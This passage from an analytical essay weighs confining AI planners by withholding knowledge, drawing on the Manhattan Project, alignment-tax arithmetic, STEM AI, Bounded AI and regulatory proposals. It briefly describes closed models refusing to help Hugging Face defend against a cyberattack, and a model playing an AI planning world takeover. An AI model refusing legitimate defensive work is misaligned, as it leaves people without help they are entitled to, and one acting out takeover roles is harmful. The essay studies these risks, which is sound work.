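Broad knowledge can also make a system safer. A planner that knows nothing about swimmers can't recognise the problem with dosing chlorine next to a bathing beach. Drexler suggests training models on news, law, fiction and other records to predict which actions people would approve of, then using these predictions to check proposed plans.

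The 2019 report still treats withholding information as a useful control. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. Designers could therefore combine the two approaches by having a broadly trained system check a narrow one's plans, without giving the broad system control of the pumps.

Drexler returned to the subject after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers could also adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training or a prompt. Drexler judged that these methods kept models to their tasks imperfectly, but within limits. He worried more that language models can play many roles, including that of an AI planning to take over the world. A model restricted only in its task still has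 the knowledge to play such a role if a prompt or a flaw in its training leads it to.

### What happens when the planner has to ask

Designers who prefer a narrow planner can let it request facts as it works. This helps only if the planner recognises that it needs something and then gets the right answer. Suppose it needs an outside fact on a share p of its steps, recognises a share s of those needs, and receives correct answers to a share a of the resulting requests. The probability of an unmet need at each step is then

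p × (1 − s × a)

The table uses invented numbers and the earlier assumption that one unmet need ruins a project. In this example, the planner needs an outside fact on 2% of its steps.

| Needs recognised | Requests answered correctly | Unmet needs per step | 50-step projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request channel | – | 2% | 36% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| 75% | 90% | 0.65% | 72% |
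| 100% | 90% | 0.2% | 90% |

When the planner recognises half of its needs, making every answer correct raises the share of finished projects by only about three percentage points. Recognising every need raises it by more than thirty. Designers would therefore gain little from better experts if the planner rarely recognised when it needed them.

It may be optimistic to assume that the planner would recognise half of its needs. The confined planner at the water plant is 80% confident that mineral scale is blocking the pipe, so it has little reason to ask an ecologist anything. It might ask after two acid washes have failed. That is soon enough if the mistake only wastes a summer, but it would be too late if the first visible sign of the mistake were a poisoned reservoir.

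The ecologist, who knows when mussels spawn but has never seen the pressure readings, may not see the connection either, and so has no reason to mention mussels to the plant's operators. The same thing happened with the unit distance problem, which geometers were studying without the tools that number theorists had.

One remedy is a reviewer who knows both fields and reads the plans without waiting to be asked. If the reviewer caught 60% of the needs the planner misses, and 90% of the answers were still correct, the share of finished projects would rise from 58% to 76%. A human reviewer might be too slow to read every plan. A broadly trained AI could read them all, but the designers would have built a system with the knowledge they were trying to keep out of the planner. They would have to rely on limiting what that system could do.

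### How answers loosen the confinement

When the planner recognises half of its needs and makes no unnecessary requests, it asks for one fact every two projects on average. Suppose its designers train it to ask whenever it is slightly unsure. It now recognises 90% of its needs, but also sends a request on one in five of the steps where it needs nothing. It finishes 83% of its projects instead of 58%, but makes about 11 requests per project, more than twenty times as many as before.

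Each answer can give the planner more information than it requested. If an ecologist explains that mussel larvae settle in the pipe when the water warms, the planner also learns that animals live in the lake and breed in a particular season. A written explanation also contains evidence about how people reason and try to convince one another, which is the kind of knowledge safety researchers most want to withhold.

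A fixed menu of remedies would reveal less. Choosing one of eight conveys at most three bits, but the right remedy has to be on the menu already. Resetting the planner after each project stops the answers from accumulating. But if the operators save the answers and use them for further training, the planner may recover much of the withheld subject, since models can relearn a missing skill from very little text.

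Drexler's catalogue allows a compromise because it can store "if–then" rules for later use. One rule might be to dose chlorine when the intake water passes a certain temperature, with no mention of mussels. This would work until conditions changed. If a species that spawned in autumn replaced the mussels, a planner with only the rule could not tell that it was dosing at the wrong time.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

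The Manhattan Project is an example of people working without knowledge from outside their own jobs. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes its strict policy of compartmentalisation, under which workers generally received only the information their work seemed to require.

Richard Feynman was a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls a problem at Oak Ridge, where another part of the project was separating the explosive form of uranium from the rest. Senior staff there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them knew even less. Oak Ridge kept getting certain measurements wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what the staff were doing. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

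During the visit, Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of uranium solution. He asked if they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said yes. When he asked if it would explode, they were astonished. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at sustaining a chain reaction. By Feynman's account, a dangerous reaction in water needed only about a hundredth as much uranium.

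A request channel would probably not have helped, because nobody at Oak Ridge had reason to ask about neutrons. The Army knew one relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion because it didn't know another. Segrè noticed the danger because he knew the physics and happened to see the container while there for a different reason.

Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain how to make the plant safe. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood how the process worked, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plants.

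When Feynman returned a few months later to check the drawings, he didn't recognise one of the symbols. He guessed that it was a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault in their design. Feynman calls this luck, but it suggests that a question can help a planner while revealing very little, by directing its attention to something it already knows how to work out. Feynman's question wouldn't have helped before the engineers understood the danger, and such a question wouldn't help a planner that had never heard of mussels.

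The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. But the details come from his own entertaining memoir, and people are more likely to retell a story about a narrowly avoided disaster than one about a harmless gap in knowledge.

Feynman's other example is from Los Alamos, where young soldiers with engineering ability used punched-card machines to calculate what would happen inside the bomb. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. Feynman then got permission to explain the work to them, and they completed nine in the next three months. Their rate increased ninefold, which Feynman describes as nearly tenfold.

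*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives similar figures. The group had been completing fewer than one problem a month, then completed twelve between April and July 1945, which is also three a month. Archer thinks Feynman's explanation probably came in April, after a month in which the group finished nothing.

The explanation may not have caused the whole increase. Archer attributes much of it to running up to three problems through the machines at once. If that alone tripled the output, other changes account for another factor of three. The operators had also been gaining experience since the previous spring, and Feynman had replaced a supervisor who was distracted by the machines. New multiplying machines had been in use since November 1944, though they hadn't prevented the poor result in March. The explanation might have led the operators to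 run several problems at once, since Archer says they found ways to work more efficiently after hearing it. But Archer relies on Feynman's recollections for the effect of the explanation, so the two accounts aren't independent evidence of what caused the improvement.

Part of the effect was also motivation. The soldiers were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war, and began working at night without supervision. An artificial planner may not need this kind of encouragement. The soldiers might also have discovered some of their improvements from the cards alone, without outside knowledge. For example, they noticed that an error on one card spread only to nearby cards in each cycle, so they could correct it by recalculating about 10 cards instead of all 50.

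Sometimes the secrecy did little harm. Archer reports that IBM couldn't send anyone to assemble the machines because it didn't know where they were going. The Army instead assigned an IBM maintenance expert who had been drafted. He arrived three days after the machines, and by then Feynman and two colleagues had done most of the assembly themselves.

Alex Wellerstein writes in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* that scientists feared secrecy would "gut the scientific process" but were also desperately afraid of the information spreading. Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist, argued after the war that secrecy had slowed the work. Even so, Goldberg notes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Los Alamos designed and built the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. The project can't be rerun without compartments to measure how much they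 slowed it.

The comparison with a confined planner is also limited because the workers at Oak Ridge had ordinary human knowledge except in certain subjects, while a strictly confined planner might lack far more. The workers could also learn from visitors such as Segrè and Feynman, and the Army could relax its rules when it saw a good reason.

Those visitors came from Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss the whole design. Klaus Fuchs, who was passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, also worked there, so compartments at Oak Ridge couldn't protect what he already knew. In a system of joined specialists, the component that knows enough to connect them would be similarly valuable, and it could do the most damage if its training had gone wrong.

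## Would the cost make confined designs uncompetitive?

A confined design reduces risk only if people use it instead of something more dangerous. Whether they will depends on whether it is competitive, which can mean that it is good enough for a given job, or close enough to its rivals that buyers and developers choose it. Some safety researchers use a more demanding standard, which is whether the design could handle the few tasks that matter most, such as research on making more powerful AI safe.

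A confined planner could be good enough for the water plant and still be uncompetitive. Suppose the plant has fifteen shutdowns a year without a planner, and its reserve tanks can cope with ten. A confined planner that lowers the number to nine is good enough. But if another company offers an unrestricted planner that lowers it to four for the same price, the city will probably buy that one. We can't tell from either figure whether a similar design could do safety research.

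In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses the competitiveness of the training process and the finished product separately. A training process is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. A product is competitive if it can do what people want advanced AI to do. Confinement can make both less competitive, because a developer may need a separate model for every field, and each model may lack something its users need.

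### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance a safer system gives up, or the extra money or time it needs, compared with a less safe one. If a confined design needs 1.9 times as much compute as an unconfined one to reach the same result, the tax is 90% more compute. If no amount of extra compute, money or time would produce the result, the tax is infinite.

Two tests help show whether a tax is bearable. The first is whether it is infinite, meaning that an unsafe system could devise and carry out plans that the safe one never could. The second is whether the safe system is too limited to ever do safety research better than people can. A design with both faults is close to useless against the largest risks, since it can't replace the unsafe system or help anyone make that system safer. A design with only the first fault could still help researchers find a better method.

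Under a strict reading of the test, almost every confined design has an infinite tax on something, because every boundary puts the best solution to some problem out of reach. A more useful test is therefore how well a design can perform at best on important tasks.

When the tax is finite, its size affects how many developers will accept it. A company might comply with a rule that reduces its output by 0.1%, but hire lawyers, move abroad or work in secret to escape one that reduces it by 80%.

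### From a slowdown to a lag

The filtering experiments express their losses as slowdowns, but developers and buyers usually compare systems by how many months apart they are. Suppose the effective compute behind the best models, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, grows by a factor of g each year. Then

lag in years = ln(slowdown) / ln(g)

This is how long a confined developer would take to reach the level its unrestricted rival has today. The table applies the formula to slowdowns from the earlier experiments and to one invented example. The fourfold and tenfold growth rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

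| Slowdown | Where it comes from | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | Neighbouring subjects after filtering out biology | 20 days | 12 days |
| 1.6 | Neighbouring subjects after localising and removing biology | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1.9 | The invented example of a 3% rise in loss | 5.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 30 | Medicine itself after document filtering | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

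The 30-fold slowdown is on the withheld subject itself, so the smaller figures are the better guide for a planner whose job lies elsewhere.

Progress is too uneven for any single growth rate to be reliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's base models improved little at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. In that earlier period, most of the company's progress came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

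Faster growth shortens the lag only if the slowdown stays the same. If confinement lowers the exponent of the scaling law from α to α′, the slowdown rises as models get bigger, and the lag lengthens by

1 − α′/α

years every year, whatever the growth rate. With the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.04, the confined developer falls another ten weeks behind each year. A design that looks competitive when it is launched could therefore become uncompetitive later, even if its developer spends as much as everyone else.

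A true ceiling has no equivalent in months, because waiting for more compute won't lift it.

### How large a gap buyers accept

Buyers in 2026 often chose models that were some months behind the best. The clearest evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained weights are published for anyone to run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. At fourfold growth per year, those lags correspond to slowdowns by factors of about 1.4 and 2.0. The conversion is rough, because the index measures test scores and because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

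Companies still use these models heavily. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The article describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which argues that buyers care more about whether a model is good enough to be useful than about its raw capability. RedMonk thinks open models became good enough between April and July 2026.

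Airbnb's chief executive gave similar reasons in October 2025, saying the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and performed well enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models.

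Usage figures can exaggerate how far buyers have moved to open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. These figures don't conflict, because they are from different years and cheap models process more text per dollar. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes a Mozilla report in which 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% used open ones, so many companies must use both, choosing according to the job.

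### When a cheaper, weaker model is the better buy

A lower price can make up for a lower score. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

Whether that is a bargain depends on what a failure costs. Let the dearer model cost 1 unit per task and Ergo 0.1, and let F be the cost of putting a failed task right. The average cost per task is then

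Ergo: 0.1 + 0.35F

Claude Opus 5.5: 1 + 0.15F

and the two are equal when F is 4.5. Below that, Ergo is the better buy. On another coding benchmark Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo* (2026). If the same ratio of prices held there, Ergo would be worth choosing as long as each failure cost less than about $63 to fix. That could be true of a program that fails an automatic test and runs again, but not of a mistake that takes an engineer all afternoon to find.

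By the same reasoning, a cheap confined planner is attractive where failures cost little and are easy to notice. A shutdown at the water plant probably costs far more than the planner does, so the city would have little reason to accept five extra shutdowns to save money on the planner.

### Why tolerance of a gap isn't tolerance of confinement

Open-weight models are somewhat weaker general models. Their buyers give up a little capability on many tasks, and can test a model on their own work before committing. A confined design may match its rivals on nearly every task but fail completely on the few that need the missing subject. If those tasks are rare, the buyer may not encounter one until after the purchase.

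An ordinary lag also closes with time. A company that waits three months will have an open model that matches or nearly matches today's best closed one. But waiting won't give a planner the knowledge of ecology that its designers are deliberately leaving out.

Buyers of open models also get something in return for the gap, because they pay less and can keep their data private by running the model on their own machines. Confinement doesn't automatically offer either benefit. A narrow model may be smaller and so cheaper to run, but its developer has to spread the cost of training over fewer customers. The main benefit of confinement is a lower risk to everyone, and a buyer who pays more for a confined model receives only a small share of that benefit.

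Buyers may switch to another model when a safety restriction blocks their work, as happened in an incident described by @IT. After a cyberattack, the AI company Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. The company then defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without that restriction. The closed models' safeguards limited what they would do rather than what they knew, but a customer whose planner can't recognise mussels would have the same reason to switch.

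Some buyers accept restrictions for reasons unrelated to performance. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to people whose organisations couldn't use Chinese models because of compliance rules or concern for their brand, even though those were the best open models at the time. If insurers or regulators treated confined designs as safer, some buyers might choose them for similar reasons.

There is also some sign of a market for narrow systems. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive tasks, and that this will bring more investment in efficient models for particular fields. But most of these models will probably be general models with extra training, as most specialized models are today, so they will keep the knowledge that a confined design is meant to exclude.

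Leading developers can tolerate much less slowdown than buyers can. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At fourfold annual growth, six weeks corresponds to a 1.17-fold slowdown. That would cover the 1.05-fold slowdown that Shilov and colleagues measured on general knowledge, but not the 1.6-fold slowdown in neighbouring subjects.

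### Could a confined system do safety research?

If a confined system can do one extremely valuable thing, it matters less that the system is some months behind. The best-known proposal for such a system is STEM AI, which would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect the model's internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

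Hubinger considers the product's competitiveness one of the proposal's biggest difficulties, because so many uses of AI lie outside the subjects the model is confined to. But a confined model that designed new medicines or very small machines might bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI, and the developer could spend the proceeds on making other systems safe.

The training process is harder to judge. When Hubinger wrote in 2020, it was unclear how well machine learning would do on difficult science compared with language. It has since done very well on difficult science, but general-purpose systems produced the most striking mathematical results. Specialized systems have remained competitive mainly in fields with complete rules or plentiful data.

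Hubinger's most serious objection is that STEM AI is the only one of the paper's eleven proposals whose product couldn't do alignment research. It is supposed to be safe because it doesn't think about people, but aligning an AI with people's wishes requires thinking about them. STEM AI might even make matters worse by speeding up the technology needed for more powerful AI without showing anyone how to control it. Hubinger suggests that it could concentrate on technologies that might help with alignment, such as simulating a whole human brain, but considers it unclear whether this would work.

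The objection is weaker for the mathematical parts of safety research. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre describes a plan to write programs with specified properties, such as a working off-switch, and to prove that the properties hold. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. A prover that knew nothing about people could presumably help extend the method to longer programs.

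In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hard part of using an AI that only proves theorems is deciding what to prove. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would already understand intelligence well enough to design a safe AI directly. They have asked supporters of such systems which theorem would stop the next developer from building something dangerous, and have not received a satisfactory answer.

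That argument is a strong objection to relying on a prover alone, but a weaker one to having people write the specifications and the prover do the long calculations. How much this would speed up safety research depends on whether researchers spend most of their time on specifications or on proofs, and Yudkowsky and Soares clearly expect it to be specifications.

### Are the skills for the hardest tasks general?

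Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that would only persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. To succeed with wary listeners, it would have to predict many possible reactions and steer the conversation towards an unlikely result. They argue that this takes "mental gears" general enough for any problem people can think about, and that developers couldn't restrict those gears to conversation. They compare this to an AI that drives red cars very well, and say nobody should be surprised if it can also drive blue ones.

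*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes a similar point using the example of human evolution. It describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though natural selection never favoured either.

If this is right, it both strengthens and weakens the case for confinement. A planner with general methods of reasoning can better make up for missing facts, which raises r, the share of problems for which it finds a substitute. Confinement would then reduce its capability less. But the planner could also work out more of what its designers wanted to keep from it, so confinement would provide less safety. The chess models that inferred much of the rule about check without training on it are a small example of both effects.

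General methods still can't recover a fact that leaves no trace in the planner's data. A brilliant planner that had seen nothing about people might work out the idea of other agents, but not the name of the mayor or the voting record of the city council. Designers could therefore withhold much of the detail that a plan against particular people would need, although the planner would quickly find it if somebody gave it a search engine.

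Yudkowsky and Soares argue that narrowness limits usefulness, noting that people began to expect great economic change from ChatGPT but not from Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because chess has little economic value however well a machine plays it. Weather forecasting is also narrow, yet forecasters adopted learned models as soon as the models were accurate enough. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that no narrow field is both safe and important enough to protect the world from other developers' AI. They say that they have found no such field and suspect this is no accident, but they have not proved that none exists.

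In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) is more hopeful about specialists. Automating many tasks doesn't require one system that can do them all. A system skilled at a certain kind of medical research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialists can also be better at their jobs, just as a good standalone camera outperforms the one in a phone.

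People carry the phone anyway, because one device is easier to make, store and use than several. Carlsmith lists similar advantages for general AI. A factory that changes its product doesn't have to replace a flexible robot, and one assistant is easier to manage than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Broad training may also be the only practical way to build an AI that can do a task with few examples to learn from, such as designing a good railway system.

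Carlsmith's specialists may also know more than a confined design would. The medical system has to be bad at persuasion, but it might have read about people during training. It would then lose less capability from missing knowledge, but its developers would depend more on their ability to keep its skills narrow.

Carlsmith argues that, for both kinds of system, a safety method that works by limiting capability may become obsolete as the frontier advances, because developers have strong incentives to make frontier systems more capable. The method would have to lead to a better one before then. Specialists might help researchers find one, but Carlsmith warns that they may not have an adequate plan either.

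### Aiming between useful and dangerous

An AI system can be strong in some areas, such as chemistry, programming or persuasion, and weak in others. A proposal called Bounded AI rests on the conjecture that some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superhuman AI, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. A system with such a combination would be far better than people at some things and deliberately poor at others.

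AlphaFold is an example at the safe end, since it is very useful to biologists and couldn't threaten civilisation by itself. A larger system for drug research could know a great deal of chemistry without having the knowledge of politics or society it would need to manipulate people.

The zone may be narrow or empty in some fields. Much of the knowledge needed to design a medicine also helps in designing a poison, so withholding the dangerous knowledge would make the system worse at designing medicines. Designers must also understand a field well enough to predict what a system could do there. People know too little about safety research for that, so the proposal excludes it as a whole and allows only subtasks whose results people can check. Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion about STEM AI, but out of concern that the system would know too little about people.

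Part of the original case for Bounded AI is also out of date. It relied on the observation, in early 2025, that language models knew a lot but failed in surprising ways and had not yet achieved anything important by themselves. This suggested that designers could keep knowledge and skill apart fairly easily. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude, a general model, had discovered, so designers can no longer assume the two will stay apart without effort.

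Aguirre defends a wider class of systems, called Tool AI, which excludes only systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A narrow planner that outperforms people can be a tool, and so can a knowledgeable system that answers questions but doesn't act. Physicists, for example, don't need an artificial physicist if their instruments and software are good enough.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there, but admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". The argument for accepting it is that humanity can build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. Almost everyone would still receive the benefits, but people who die of a disease during the delay would not, so the case depends on how long the delay lasts and how likely the catastrophe is. It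 also depends on nobody else going ahead in the meantime.

A work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought proposes a much smaller restriction. It focuses on the ability to do AI research, because an AI that could improve AI without human help might make progress too fast to manage. Under the proposal, only an international project could train very large models meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build nearly anything else, and governments would reward especially helpful systems, such as ones that forecast events or find agreements that benefit both sides.

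Most customers would hardly notice if a model lacked knowledge of AI research, but the loss to AI companies might be enormous. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a model that can speed up the development of its own successor is worth more to its owner than to any customer.

The restriction could also weaken ordinary programming, a skill that customers do pay for. Programming is close to machine-learning engineering, and the filtering experiments found the largest losses in the subjects nearest to the one removed. Amazon built Ergo mainly for coding and office work and, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026), promotes it largely on its coding scores. No published experiment has removed knowledge of AI research from a model of this kind, so the size of any damage is unknown.

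### Rules that bind every developer

A rule requiring every supplier to leave ecology out of its planners would remove the confined design's competitive disadvantage, because the city couldn't buy an unrestricted planner instead. But the confined planner would still be less capable, so the plant would still have nine shutdowns instead of four, and the public would bear the consequences.

The most detailed recent proposal for common rules comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

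- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to develop later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
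- Regulators would hold back models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger everyone.

None of the principles requires confinement, and slowing everyone down equally doesn't help a confined design catch up. If a common speed limit reduced yearly growth from fourfold to twofold, the lag from a 1.9-fold slowdown would increase from under six months to eleven. The gap in capability at any moment would stay the same, but the confined developer would need longer to close it.

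Rules help more when they treat safer designs differently. The waiting period is an example, because a model that knows nothing about AI research loses nothing by being barred from it. If regulators also let a confined design go on sale at once but held back an unrestricted rival for another 60 to 90 days of tests, this would make up for a slowdown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 at fourfold growth. It is uncertain whether regulators would favor confinement that much, since Amodei's essay proposes no specific thresholds.

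A national law also has to account for foreign competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. With fourfold annual growth, that lead would offset a slowdown by a factor of two to four. A law that slowed American developers by more than this would put them behind, unless China adopted similar limits or lacked the chips to take advantage. For this reason, Amodei opposes stopping development and wants to combine the rules with controls on chip exports.

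The rules would also have to be enforceable, which Forethought expects to be feasible for very large training runs because only a handful of companies can afford them. Inspectors could work inside those companies and test a model at intervals during training. A company caught cheating could lose the right to train any models, while one that complied could still earn large profits from permitted systems.

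Keeping a model confined after its release is harder. Forethought warns that others might use further training to give a permitted model a prohibited ability. In experiments by Marosi and Antal, models relearned missing facts from very little text, which suggests that adding a prohibited ability could take little training. If the developer had published the weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, inspectors would have to watch everyone who downloaded them.

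Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if governments could stop everyone worldwide from building anything except systems that output proofs, the world might well be safer, but because of the enforcement rather than the proofs. The same is true of a rule that all planners must be confined. Governments able to enforce that rule could tolerate a large loss of capability, because a confined planner would then only need to be good enough for its job.
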